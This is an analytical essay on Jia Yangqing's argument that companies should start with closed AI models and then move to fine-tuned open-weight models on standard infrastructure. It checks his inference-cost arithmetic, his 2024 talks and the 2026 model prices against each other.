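# Jia Yangqing's case for open-weight models and open AI infrastructure

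## Who Jia Yangqing is and what the argument is about

Jia Yangqing, also written Yangqing Jia, is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who created Caffe, an early and widely used deep learning framework, and co-founded the cloud company Lepton AI in 2023. In talks and posts from 2024, Jia advised companies to start experimenting with the best AI model on the market, which is usually a closed model that its developer runs and sells as a service. Once a product has taken shape and produced data, Jia recommends switching to a smaller model whose trained parameters anyone can download, and training it further on the company's own data. Jia also recommends using standard infrastructure instead of building it in-house. Jia expects this approach to lower costs, give companies more control and speed up development.

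The advice is for businesses that sell to or serve other businesses. In Wallstreetcn's *After a year of entrepreneurship in Silicon Valley* (2024), the edited text of a talk to visiting Chinese entrepreneurs, Jia admits to seeing the consumer market much less clearly. The same text describes the route most concretely. Jia says North American companies first run a few hundred million tokens through a closed model, such as OpenAI's, for a few thousand dollars. They save the resulting data and use it to adapt a smaller open model. Jia called this "a relatively standard practice" by early 2024 but did not say how many companies followed it.

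One example from the talk shows what Jia hoped to gain from the second step. Jia's team asked a general model about Apple's latest financial report and got a refusal. They then took an open model with seven billion parameters, small by the standards of the time, and trained it further on the financial reports of listed North American companies. When they asked again, the answer sounded like a chief financial officer's. This is thin evidence, because an answer can have the right tone and still be inaccurate, and Jia gave no count of right and wrong answers. A general model might have done as well if it had been given the report along with the question, a technique Jia recommended six months later.

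That later version, *LLMs and Beyond with Lepton* (Jia, 2024), puts more weight on the first steps. Jia told a conference audience to begin with closed models, naming OpenAI and Anthropic, because they usually perform best and so show what is possible. The next step is to give the model outside information (search results, company records, the text of a web page) and test the results, using human judgment for summaries and conversation and ordinary statistical checks for tasks like detecting an unhappy customer. He recommended smaller, fine-tuned models only once the application had become clearer and more specialised.

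### What a company pays for

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. In September 2024, Jia explained the idea using the Chinese typewriter, which has a tray of characters instead of a keyboard. People went to libraries, counted by hand which characters tended to follow which, and moved frequent neighbours closer together on the tray, which raised typing speed by about 90 percent. Jia argued that language models do the same thing with far longer context and far more complex statistics. Jia meant the comparison to take some of the mystery out of "sometimes scary stories" about superintelligence, but did not go on to discuss how dangerous a model might be or who should be allowed to have it.

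Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it requires chips that somebody has to own or rent. With a closed model, the developer or an approved host provides the chips, and customers send requests through an API, the interface between their software and the model. Users of an open-weight model can download its parameters and run it anywhere.

Suppose two firms each run a customer-service assistant that writes 100 million tokens a month. One uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It pays $5,000 a month for output, plus a charge for the text it sends in, and the bill rises and falls in proportion to how much its customers use the assistant. The firm doesn't have to manage any chips. However, it cannot see or alter the model's weights, and it can fine-tune the model (train it further on a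 smaller, specific set of data) only if the provider offers that as a service.

The other firm downloads an open-weight model and rents a server with suitable chips by the hour. Its bill is the same whether the server answers one question or a hundred thousand, up to the machine's capacity. Its cost per token therefore depends on utilization, the share of that capacity that does useful work, and on batching, the processing of many users' requests together. The firm can fine-tune the model as far as the licence allows, but it has to keep the system running around the clock or pay someone else to do so.

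A firm can also buy an open-weight model by the token from a company that hosts it, which complicates any simple contrast between open and closed. Fortune's July prices were $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4. The first firm's $5,000 would fall to $1,500 or $87, with no server to maintain. These models differ in ability as well as price, so the comparison shows only how wide the range of prices is.

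### Open weights, open source and open infrastructure

Like most of the industry, Jia usually says "open source" where "open weights" would be exact. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that for AI models, unlike traditional software, "open source" mainly refers to open weights. The researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes the two terms in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard. He uses "open weights" to mean that anyone may download and run the trained model, and "open source" to mean that the training data and code are also available, so that others can study, change or reproduce it. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models by these definitions, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source. Some developers fall in between, including NVIDIA, which publishes much but not all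 of the data behind its Nemotron models.

Few prominent models meet the stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for an account of a model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement.

Jia's commercial argument doesn't depend on models being fully open source. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines, fine-tune it or change its hosting provider needs the weights and a licence that permits the use, but not the training data. Llama and Mistral, the models Jia named in March 2024, came with little more than weights, and the complaint that they were never truly open source doesn't refute the argument. But Jia's advice doesn't secure the benefits that require full openness, such as letting outsiders check what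 a model was trained on or rebuild it from scratch, so those benefits don't count in its favour.

For infrastructure software, "open source" has its ordinary meaning of code that anyone may read, use and modify. Examples are vLLM and SGLang, which run a model for many users at once, and Kubernetes, which distributes software across a group of machines. The case for sharing such code is that many companies test and improve the same tools, and that an application built on them can move from one cloud to another. Both arguments apply whether or not the model is open.

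The "standard" infrastructure Jia recommends can be proprietary. At a panel in December 2024, reported by the Chinese trade outlet 扬帆出海, Jia urged founders to use standardised AI infrastructure and focus on fitting models to applications rather than on raw machines. The mature components Jia had in mind included commercial cloud and software services, so a company could follow this advice and still run only proprietary software underneath its open-weight model. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *贾扬清离开英伟达再创业！GLM-5.2速度飙6.3倍，一句话造的推理引擎*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Lepton's own platform had a publicly available Python library and command-line tool, but its scheduler and cloud management system were closed.

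### From Caffe to Lepton AI

Jia began Caffe as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, in the laboratory of the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell. A forerunner, DeCAF, appeared in spring 2013 for the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest, and Caffe came out that December. It supplied the standard parts of an image-recognition network, so researchers could describe a network and train it on ordinary processors or NVIDIA's graphics chips (GPUs) without doing most of the low-level programming. The BSD licence let anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions. Microsoft, Yahoo and NVIDIA adopted it. Yahoo also built a distributed version by combining Caffe with Spark, a system for processing data across many machines.

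After working at Google Brain, Jia led AI infrastructure at Facebook. Caffe2, the successor to Caffe, became part of PyTorch in 2018, and PyTorch later became the most common framework for AI research. Jia also worked on ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, a common file format for trained models. Before such a format existed, a model from one framework would not run in another without conversion work, and chip makers had to support each framework separately. With ONNX, a developer could train a model in one framework and deploy it in another. This work probably explains Jia's liking for standard parts.

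Jia then became a vice president at Alibaba, responsible for big data and AI, and left in March 2023. Many Chinese founders were then starting companies to train large models, but Jia chose infrastructure. In the March 2024 talk, Jia gave a reason for staying out of the model business. Each new generation has to be trained from scratch at enormous expense, and the developer has perhaps a year to earn the money back. Jia also said that the existing cloud left room for a newcomer, because the big cloud companies had designed their systems to move web pages, pictures and video to users. AI moves little data between user and machine but needs vast amounts of calculation, which makes it closer to the supercomputing of the 1970s and 1980s than to web hosting. Lepton rented out computing power from several clouds and helped customers run models on it.

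NVIDIA bought the company in April 2025, for about $700 million according to 梦晨, and turned its product into DGX Cloud Lepton. Pipeline's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton* described a marketplace that gave developers access to tens of thousands of GPUs from various cloud providers. Jia stayed about 14 months. In June 2026, Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute* relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Jia had left after NVIDIA dropped a plan to open-source Lepton's core platform. Neither side had commented. Jia became an adviser to Hyperbolic, another GPU cloud company, and by the end of July had started a new company, Intent Lab, whose AI agents write software from short descriptions.

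### The statements and how far to trust them

Jia made his case in four main statements, all from 2024: a closed-door talk published in March, a LinkedIn post in July, a conference talk in September and a panel in December. He was running Lepton AI and looking for customers when he made each one.

The March text is the most detailed source but the least exact. Guo Xiaojing of Tencent Technology condensed the talk into an article, which Wallstreetcn carried, and the English version is a translation of that summary. In the introduction, Jia says that each new model costs another 1 billion to train, but in the body the same remark gives the figure as 10 billion, and neither passage names a currency. The text is a fair guide to what Jia argued, but its phrasing may be the editor's or the translator's, and each figure needs checking.

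Jia wrote the LinkedIn post himself. The September talk was ten minutes long and in English, and the source for it is a rough transcript. The transcript has "closest models" where Jia evidently said "closed-source models", for example, but the meaning is rarely in doubt. The December panel was a two-hour livestream on how Chinese AI companies can expand abroad, and the source for it is an edited record in Chinese. Lepton organised the panel with GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs and later became one of the suppliers to NVIDIA's Lepton marketplace.

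Jia was open about the commercial interest. Jia began the September talk by promising not to say much about products and ended it with an invitation to anyone who needed model APIs, custom models or GPUs. In December, Jia argued that a company that builds its own platform to save a little money loses more in staff time, and added that of course Lepton would like people to buy its platform. Lepton gained little when a customer spent its first few thousand dollars with OpenAI, so the recommendation to start with closed models is probably sincere. But Lepton gained a good deal when that customer moved on to a fine-tuned model on rented chips managed with another company's software, so the advice to take those steps needs more support than Jia's word.

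Little is on record from 2025 and 2026, and most of it is reporting about Jia rather than arguments Jia made. According to Intent Lab's launch statement, its founders spent their careers designing large systems one at a time and now want a system that can produce a thousand of them. One of the company's first demonstrations was a faster engine for running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so Jia evidently still works with such models. The statement doesn't address whether other companies should choose them. Jia's advice on that question therefore dates from a time when he could describe the gap between closed and open models as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

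## Why Jia says open models cost less to run

Jia's boldest claim about cost, made in the March 2024 talk, is that a single GPU server can support a fine-tuned open model of 7 or 13 billion parameters, and that this may be more than ten times as cost-effective as using a large closed model directly. The supporting figures, as printed by Wallstreetcn, are for a server with an NVIDIA A10, a modest data-centre chip. The server costs about $0.60 an hour, or $5,256 a year, and produces at most 2,500 tokens a second. Jia put the cost of Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at $0.10 to $0.30 per million tokens. The published text uses the word "training" for the server's work, but the calculation only makes sense for inference.

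### Reworking the A10 calculation

At full load the server would produce 9 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.07 per million. Jia's range is higher, and idle time would explain the difference. The cost would be $0.10 at about 67 percent utilization and $0.30 at about 22 percent. Even at 22 percent, the server would produce roughly 1.5 billion tokens a month, which is heavy traffic for one product.

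The saving shrinks quickly with less traffic because the rent stays the same. A firm that handles 100 million tokens a month uses 1.5 percent of the server's capacity but pays the full $438 in rent, or $4.38 per million tokens. At 10 million tokens a month, the cost is $43.80 per million, far above the top of Jia's range.

Jia gave no price for the closed model, saying only that a million tokens from one cost much more than "$0.6 per hour". Comparing a price per token with a price per hour requires knowing how many tokens the server produces in an hour. The World Economic Forum (2024) reported that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced multimodal model, cost $5 per million input tokens in May, the same spring as Jia's comparison. The A10 server matches that price at 120,000 tokens an hour, or 1.3 percent of its peak, and costs a tenth as much per token at about 13 percent, so Jia's claim holds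 comfortably for a busy server.

But it holds for a small model compared with a much larger one. Some of the saving comes from using a smaller model, and a customer could get that part from a small or cheap closed model too. In the same month, ByteDance priced its closed Doubao model at 1 yuan ($0.14) for 1.25 million tokens, or about 11 cents per million. An A10 running Llama 2 7B would have needed to be busy 60 percent of the time to match that price. Other Chinese companies followed with steep price cuts, and some offered weaker models free.

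Jia warned the audience about traffic, saying that the running cost is not high if there is enough of it. He estimated that a chatbot feels responsive at about 20 tokens a second, more than twice the speed at which most people read. At that rate, the server can handle 125 conversations at once at its peak, and it would need to average about 28, day and night, to reach Jia's cost of $0.30 per million tokens. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, and it is one reason he would have companies start with a closed model.

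### How Lepton could profit from a large model

In July 2024, Lepton charged $2.80 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's biggest open-weight model. Jia wrote on LinkedIn that people often asked how Lepton could make money at that price, including "a leading GPU provider". He answered with a list of seven techniques.

The most important way to cut costs is to run large batches. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and with a large model this takes longer than the arithmetic. One reading can serve many requests, so the host can produce more tokens per hour with the same chips. Jia said that each request receives about 30 tokens a second, and that batching often raises total output tenfold or more. Dynamic batching makes this practical when requests arrive at different times. The software adds each new request to a batch that is already running,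 so processing doesn't have to wait for a full batch.

Input is also cheap to process. A model generates its answer one token at a time, but it can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, a step called prefilling. Jia said the input is typically three to ten times as long as the output, and hosts charge for both.

Quantization stores the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they take up. A model with 405 billion parameters then needs about 405 gigabytes instead of 810. A standard server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the smaller version fits on one machine and leaves room for bigger batches.

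In speculative decoding, a smaller, faster model guesses the easy words and the large model checks them. Jia's example was predicting "you" after "it is good to see", which hardly requires 405 billion parameters. Many requests also share the same text, such as the standing instructions at the top of a company's prompts. With prompt caching, the host processes that text once and keeps the result. A host can also match chips to tasks, using large GPUs for large models, small ones for small models, and different types for prefilling and for writing output.

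Measurements from 2026 confirm that cost depends heavily on batch size. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar*, a benchmark of a mid-sized open model, an H100 costs $0.18 per million tokens when each user receives 38 tokens a second and $0.37 when each receives 78. On AMD's MI325X chip, SemiAnalysis put the cost at about $0.23 with 64 simultaneous requests and $0.75 with 16. These figures cover only the time machines are in use, so idle hours add to the cost.

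At Lepton's price, one continuous request producing 30 output tokens a second would generate 108,000 tokens an hour and earn about $0.30, or $1.21 if three billed input tokens accompanied each output token. Suppose the machine rents for $16 an hour, or $2 for each of its eight chips. The host would then need about 53 simultaneous requests to cover the rent from output alone, or 14 if it also counted the input. This calculation excludes staff costs and assumes that reading the input takes no extra time, that each user still gets 30 tokens a second in the larger batch, and that the requests never stop.

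Jia published a similar calculation on Twitter, which survives in a summary by another hosting company, Atlas Cloud's *The Math Behind Inference for Llama3.1 405B*. It assumes ten simultaneous requests that together produce 300 output tokens a second, with ten input tokens for each output token. At $2.80 per million tokens, that brings in $798.34 a day, against $670.08 to rent eight H100s on demand. The arithmetic is right, but the margin is only 16 percent, and an average of eight requests instead of ten would turn it into a loss. The result depends even more on the length of the prompts. With three input tokens per output token, the bottom of the range in Jia's LinkedIn post, revenue falls to about $290 a day and the host loses $380 a day.

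Jia listed several of these weaknesses himself, according to Atlas Cloud. Traffic varies, and a host with sudden peaks must rent chips at the higher on-demand rate. Speculative decoding helps little when the machine is busy, though a host can switch it on in quiet periods. The LinkedIn post's claim of profit applies only "with reasonable traffic".

This explains how a host can stay in business at $2.80, but the customer's saving was much smaller than tenfold. GPT-4o's input price was less than twice Lepton's, though its higher output price made the full gap wider. Most of the advantage in the A10 calculation disappeared once the open model was also large.

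### What open weights add to the saving

None of the seven techniques needs open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic can batch, cache and quantize as well as Lepton could, and they have far more traffic. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner argues that batch sizes and hardware give the model labs the advantage. A company that runs a private copy of an open model is in the weakest position, because it can batch only its own users' requests.

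Open weights also lower the price by letting a host sell a model it did not pay to develop. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, says in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) that the only costs that matter for such a host are "GPUs and energy", whereas Anthropic's prices also have to cover research. The engineer Goedecke cites gross margins of 70 to 80 percent on inference at the leading closed providers. If those figures are right, a host with the same running costs and no margin could charge 20 to 30 percent as much, but closed providers would also have plenty of room to cut their prices.

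Hosts also compete to sell the same model. When the French developer Mistral released Mixtral, the price of a million output tokens fell within days from $1.60 at the first host to $0.27 at another, and then one company offered it free. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Race to the Bottom* called the advertised speeds impossible and found the free service too restricted to test properly, so some of those prices were closer to advertising. The price of Llama 3.1 405B fell more durably. Lepton charged $2.80 a million tokens in July 2024. The price list in Lambda's *The Lowest Cost* showed $0.80 in early 2025, and SF Compute's *Large Scale Inference* showed $0.50 for input and $1.50 for output in March 2026. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* listed no providers, so anyone still using the model would have to run it without other customers to share the machine.

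Some developers now want a share of what hosts earn. *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot can take up to 30 percent under that agreement, which puts part of the development cost back into the price.

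### Staff time and lost opportunity

At the December 2024 panel, Jia argued that companies were focusing on the wrong cost. He said chief executives and technology chiefs spend huge amounts of time on whether an H100 costs $2.10 or $2.00 an hour, and to save that nominal 5 percent they may end up with a machine that cuts out after two hours and 59 minutes. He argued that staff are a start-up's largest expense and lost opportunity is larger still, so it makes no sense to tie up two to five people on a home-made platform that saves a few thousand a year. In the record published by 扬帆出海, he compares the urge to build such platforms to chickenpox, saying that after going through it twice, companies find that the least troublesome option is best.

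The argument is sound for small companies and weaker for large ones. A price difference of ten cents per chip per hour comes to about $7,000 a year on eight chips, which buys very little engineering time. On a thousand chips it comes to $876,000, enough to employ several people to find a better deal. Jia was addressing founders, and he was open about hoping to sell them a platform.

It also works against the A10 calculation. The firm with 100 million tokens a month would pay $438 for its server and $500 for the same number of tokens at GPT-4o's input price. The $62 difference would cover perhaps an hour of an engineer's time, and somebody has to install the model, keep it running and test each new version. Stephanie Palazzolo reported for The Information in 2023 that open models often cost more than OpenAI's because OpenAI's price includes the work of running the model.

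So the December argument supports managed services, whether or not the model is open. Renting a managed platform takes less work than building one. Buying an open model by the token takes even less, but using a closed API is at least as easy. A company that followed Jia's advice on staff time could reasonably stay with a closed model until its bill was large enough for the savings from switching to cover the cost of the move.

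### Prices in 2026

The market and its prices have changed since 2024. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* described a "full-scale price war" in July 2026. Output from DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 1 percent as much as output from Claude Opus 4.8, and the model came close to Opus in tests of complex coding. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for high-volume work, by 80 percent three weeks after launch, while Anthropic kept its top models at premium prices.

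| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | July 2026 | Gordon |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25 | Summer 2026 | Axios |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | July 2026 | Gordon |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | $6 | August 2026 | 吕 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | July 2026 | Gordon |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 27 yuan (about $3.90) at peak hours | From 17 August 2026 | 吕 |
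| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | $0.28 | Summer 2026 | Axios |

Jia's tenfold price difference is easy to find in this list, but Grok 4.6, a closed model, costs less than half as much as the open Kimi K3. In July, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) compared the prices of groups of models, assuming nine input tokens for each output token. The median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90 percent cheaper. To save as much as Jia promised, a buyer therefore has to choose a cheap open model and check that it is good enough.

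Some companies have reported cutting their AI costs by switching to open models. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* reports that Sully.ai, whose software writes medical notes, cut its inference costs by 90 percent when it replaced a closed model. NVIDIA sells the chips involved, so it had reason to pick a flattering case. Gordon reports that Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models.

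Much of the price gap has causes other than open weights. Gordon also points to cheap Chinese electricity, labs that give up profit for market share, and a shortage of advanced chips that forces them to economise. Prices can rise once labs stop competing for market share. In August, DeepSeek raised the peak price of V4-Pro output from 6 yuan to 27 yuan per million tokens, and it charges half that off-peak. A firm that bought 100 million output tokens a month for $87 in July would now pay up to about $390. Because the weights are open, the firm can look for a cheaper host, which a Grok customer cannot do.

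Average costs have been converging too. An index by the research firm Silicon Data, which 吕 cites, shows the average cost per million tokens falling from $3.07 for closed models and rising from $0.66 for open ones. 吕 attributes the rise to heavier use of open models. Heavier use explains larger total bills, but a higher average cost per token more likely reflects a move to expensive open models such as Kimi K3.

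Small models still cost about what Jia said they did. Venice, a reseller, listed Inkling 2 Mini at $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens in *Models*, its price list from 24 November 2026. The model's maker, Thinking Machines Lab, released the first Inkling with open weights. For about the same price, companies now get a far more capable model than Llama 2 7B. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so a company gives up less capability by choosing a small one.

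The price of any fixed level of ability is falling fast for everyone. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Other estimates it cites vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the price falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Erol and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024.

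If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a company could get a tenfold saving just by waiting a year to a year and a half. A company that spends that time fine-tuning an open model and building a service around it may find that a closed API now offers the same ability at the same price. It can keep its price advantage by moving to newer open models as they appear, but each move requires more fine-tuning and testing, which takes more of the staff time that Jia told founders to save.

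## Control, faster development and a shared ecosystem

If waiting a year can save as much as switching models, cost alone is a weak reason to leave a closed provider. Jia also argues that open models give companies control over the model and faster development, and that the whole market gains when many companies build on the same few models.

### From a closed trial to a fine-tuned model

According to Wallstreetcn's record of the March 2024 talk, Jia argued that companies should get quality first and deal with cost afterwards. He compared the trade-off to cars, none of which is fast, cheap and good all at once. A trial on the best closed model shows whether the idea works and records what real users ask. A trial of 300 million tokens would produce about 300,000 exchanges of a thousand tokens each.

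Jia cares more about this record than about the choice of model. He argued that large models have similar structures and differ in quality mostly because of their data and engineering. A company that trains the next version of its model on user feedback therefore gains an advantage. Small models suit this cycle because they are cheap to retrain. Jia compared large models to people with PhDs and small ones to graduates with better practical skills.

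In his talks, Jia does not mention a legal problem with this route. In 2024, the commercial terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic barred customers from using the models' output to develop competing models. Whether a company's in-house support assistant competes with OpenAI depends on how broadly "competing" is interpreted, so the company has to check its contract before it trains on saved answers. Training on its users' questions, its own documents and answers written by its staff carries less legal risk. But staff-written answers take far more labour than saved ones, which makes the second step more expensive than Jia suggests.

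Jia's only worked example of that step is the model trained on company filings, and he reported no scores for it. In the published account, the model replies, "No problem, thank you for your question", which contains no fact about Apple. Jia did not name the general model that refused to answer, and he did not describe any test questions. A fair test would give both models the same filings and the same new questions, then count the correct answers. Even a model that passed would need retraining when Apple next reported its results.

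Another of Jia's examples shows more clearly what a company can add. A patient asks, "How were my test results from yesterday?" To answer, the system needs the patient's records and some knowledge of how laboratories, clinics and insurers work together. A healthcare company has both, unlike a model developer. But the company could give the same records to a closed model, so the example supports using its own data more than using open weights.

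### What a company controls and what it has to maintain

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its customers' questions in-house and choose the country where the model runs. At the December 2024 panel, reported by 扬帆出海, Jia said companies were paying more attention to sovereignty and the security of their technology, and called the trend unavoidable. Alex, the chief executive of GMI Cloud, had noticed it especially among European companies. Another panellist, Liu Wuhua, overstated the case when he said most countries required AI training data to stay within their borders, but a company that does face such a rule can place an open-weight model wherever the rule requires.

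The company also controls changes to the model. It can keep one version for years, whereas a closed provider can retire a model that its customers still use. The company can also change hosts without changing models, though popular hosts may drop an old model, as they did with Llama 3.1 405B.

Switching models is harder than it looks. Many services accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a developer can often switch by editing a line or two of code. In the September 2024 talk, Jia warned that this creates a "false sense of interchangeability". A new model may respond differently to the same prompt, invent different facts or answer too slowly for the product. The developer has to retest the application after every switch, whether the new model is open or closed.

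Jia acknowledged how much other work is involved, citing a Google paper's argument that the model is a small part of a working machine-learning system. Staff also have to collect data, check that it fits the task, keep the service stable and watch the quality of its answers. A company that hosts its own model must also patch the serving software, control who has access and protect the fine-tuned weights, which may reproduce private text from the training data.

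Hardware also fails. Alex cited a report by Meta on a 54-day training run that was interrupted 466 times. Of those interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and most of these were caused by hardware faults. Meta was using an enormous cluster. A company with one server would see far fewer failures, but it might have no spare machine when that server failed.

Closed providers can offer much of the same control with less of this work. OpenAI sells fine-tuning for some of its models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google host closed models in cloud regions the customer chooses. The provider maintains the system and regularly releases better models. Jia's change of mind also helps their case. He had strongly believed that open models would soon catch up, but six months later he expected a lasting gap.

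Closed providers don't usually let a customer take a fine-tuned model elsewhere, run it on machines with no outside connection or keep it after the provider withdraws it. These freedoms matter to a defence contractor or a hospital with strict data rules. A company that needs none of them gains little from controlling its own model and still has to maintain it.

### Where the time saving comes from

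Jia's best example of fast development is Elmo Chat, Lepton's free browser extension for summarising web pages and videos. Lepton's only front-end engineer built it in two days using WizardLM, an open-weight model that Lepton offered through an API. To support Japanese, the team mainly had to translate the prompt. Jia said other companies had cut development time from months to days by writing prompts and fine-tuning models.

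Elmo was quick to build because a capable model was already running behind an API. A closed model would have saved the engineer the same work, and Jia did not mention any fine-tuning.

Open weights also save time by letting outsiders improve how a model runs without asking its developer. Jia's new company, Intent Lab, did this with GLM-5.2. According to 梦晨, its AI agents received a single instruction to rework NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM inference software for that model and one type of NVIDIA machine. They raised output on two machines from 102 to 647 tokens a second, a 6.3-fold gain.

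Most of the gain came from speculative decoding, which Intent Lab credits with a 400 percent improvement. Changes to the low-level calculations, the runtime software and communication between chips added 24, 16 and 18 percent. The four improvements would multiply to a gain of about 8.5-fold, so they must overlap or come from separate measurements. Still, only Anthropic and its approved hosts could attempt similar optimizations with Claude.

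The agents wrote part of the code in PTX and SASS, the low-level instruction languages of NVIDIA's chips, so a company that moved GLM-5.2 to another maker's chips would have to rewrite that part.

### Rival chips and NVIDIA's lead

Jia's argument about a shared ecosystem starts with CUDA, the software developers use to program NVIDIA's chips. Researchers at almost every major company rewrote their AI frameworks to use it. Other chip makers tried to make their products compatible, but Jia called their compatibility software "fragile" because it had to support many kinds of model, and an unusual one could break the whole workflow.

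By March 2024, fewer people were writing models from scratch and more were fine-tuning existing ones. Jia estimated that a chip able to run Llama and Mistral could meet about 80 percent of demand, so a rival chipmaker could concentrate on a few popular model designs instead of supporting every special case. Cloud companies also wanted a second chip supplier. Jia gave no source for the 80 percent figure, which is probably his impression from working with many customers.

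In the same talk, Jia predicted that NVIDIA would keep at least 80 percent of the AI hardware market for three to five years, with room for two or three other good chip makers. This is compatible with the first claim, because a fifth of a fast-growing market is a large business. Together, the two claims mean that Jia expected open models to make entry easier for NVIDIA's rivals without ending its dominance.

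By late 2026, the first prediction looks right about how rivals would enter the market, though the leading open models have changed. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) lists a comparison of DeepSeek V4 on Huawei, NVIDIA and AMD chips over the first 43 days after its release. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Huawei gained this work for its chips by supporting one popular family of models.

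DeepSeek would have had good reason to use Huawei's chips even if it had kept its weights private. TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition* describes how competitors gained ground in China while NVIDIA's exports there stalled. TechRadar also reported that OpenAI was discussing the use of Amazon's Trainium chips. A large closed developer has the resources to adapt its own model to a new chip, so competition in hardware doesn't depend on open models, though they matter more to a chip maker without such a partner.

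The market-share forecast, made in March 2024 for three to five years ahead, is not due until between March 2027 and March 2029. Jia didn't specify whether he meant revenue or the number of chips, or whether to count the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which would lower NVIDIA's share. His forecast of "no less than 80%" could therefore be right on one measure and wrong on another.

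### Many clouds and standard parts

At the December panel, Jia applied the idea of shared parts to computing power. Because a chatbot exchanges little data with its user, the chips can be far away. A company could put some capacity in the eastern United States and some in the west, or look for cheap electricity anywhere in the world and, as Jia put it, just run a network cable there. Software such as Lepton's would present these machines as one system. Jia said the wider choice of suppliers would cut costs, which are hard to control if every machine is in northern Virginia or Oregon.

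The plan suits inference better than training. Jia had said in March that chips working together on training often need connections of several hundred gigabits a second, far faster than an ordinary cloud network. A company can send separate users' questions to different clouds, but it can't easily split one large training job between them. Rules that keep data in one country also shrink the pool. And the company has to trust the security of every supplier in it, which is a real concern when a SemiAnalysis newsletter from 2026 carries the title *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. ("Neoclouds" are the newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.)

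Jia gave similar advice about software. He said technical founders in China tend to build everything themselves because they expect other people's components to bring more bugs, while North American founders assemble products from mature parts. Lepton, though small, paid for at least ten business services, including Slack and GitHub. Jia expected AI infrastructure to follow databases, which companies now buy as a finished service instead of installing them on rented virtual machines.

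Coding agents have since weakened that argument. *创始人贾扬清从英伟达离职，英伟达收购LeptonAI仅一年即决裂* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that developers can now ask an agent to write deployment scripts, repair settings and connect open-source tools. An in-house platform then needs much less staff time, which was the main cost in Jia's calculation.

Jia's views seem to have moved too. In the post announcing Intent Lab, he wrote that for fifty years it made sense to build one piece of software and sell it to as many people as possible, even if their needs differed. He now expects far more software, much of it tailored to its users. He also wrote that there is still a real gap between code that runs and software a company would want to keep in production for years. So the case for standard parts still holds where reliability matters most, but it is weaker than in 2024.

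### Lepton at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's purchase of Lepton gave Jia's multi-cloud idea a much larger test. Lepton had about 20 employees and owned no data centres, according to 智东西's *曝贾扬清离开英伟达！公司去年48亿卖身* (2026). In May 2025, within about two months of the deal, NVIDIA announced a GPU marketplace called DGX Cloud Lepton. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton for GPU Access across Multi-Cloud Platforms* (2025) names CoreWeave, Foxconn and SoftBank among the suppliers. NVIDIA promised developers a single workflow that they could keep when they changed cloud providers, though all the chips on the marketplace came from NVIDIA.

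Accounts differ on what happened next. 梦晨 writes that DGX Cloud Lepton had largely stopped serving outside customers by mid-2025, which would be almost as soon as it opened. NVIDIA's product page describes it as a working service and features the neuroscience company Prima Mente as a customer. 虎嗅网 says in one place that "Lepton" had stopped and in another that "DGX Lepton" had, so reports that the NVIDIA service stopped may have begun with the closure of Lepton's original service.

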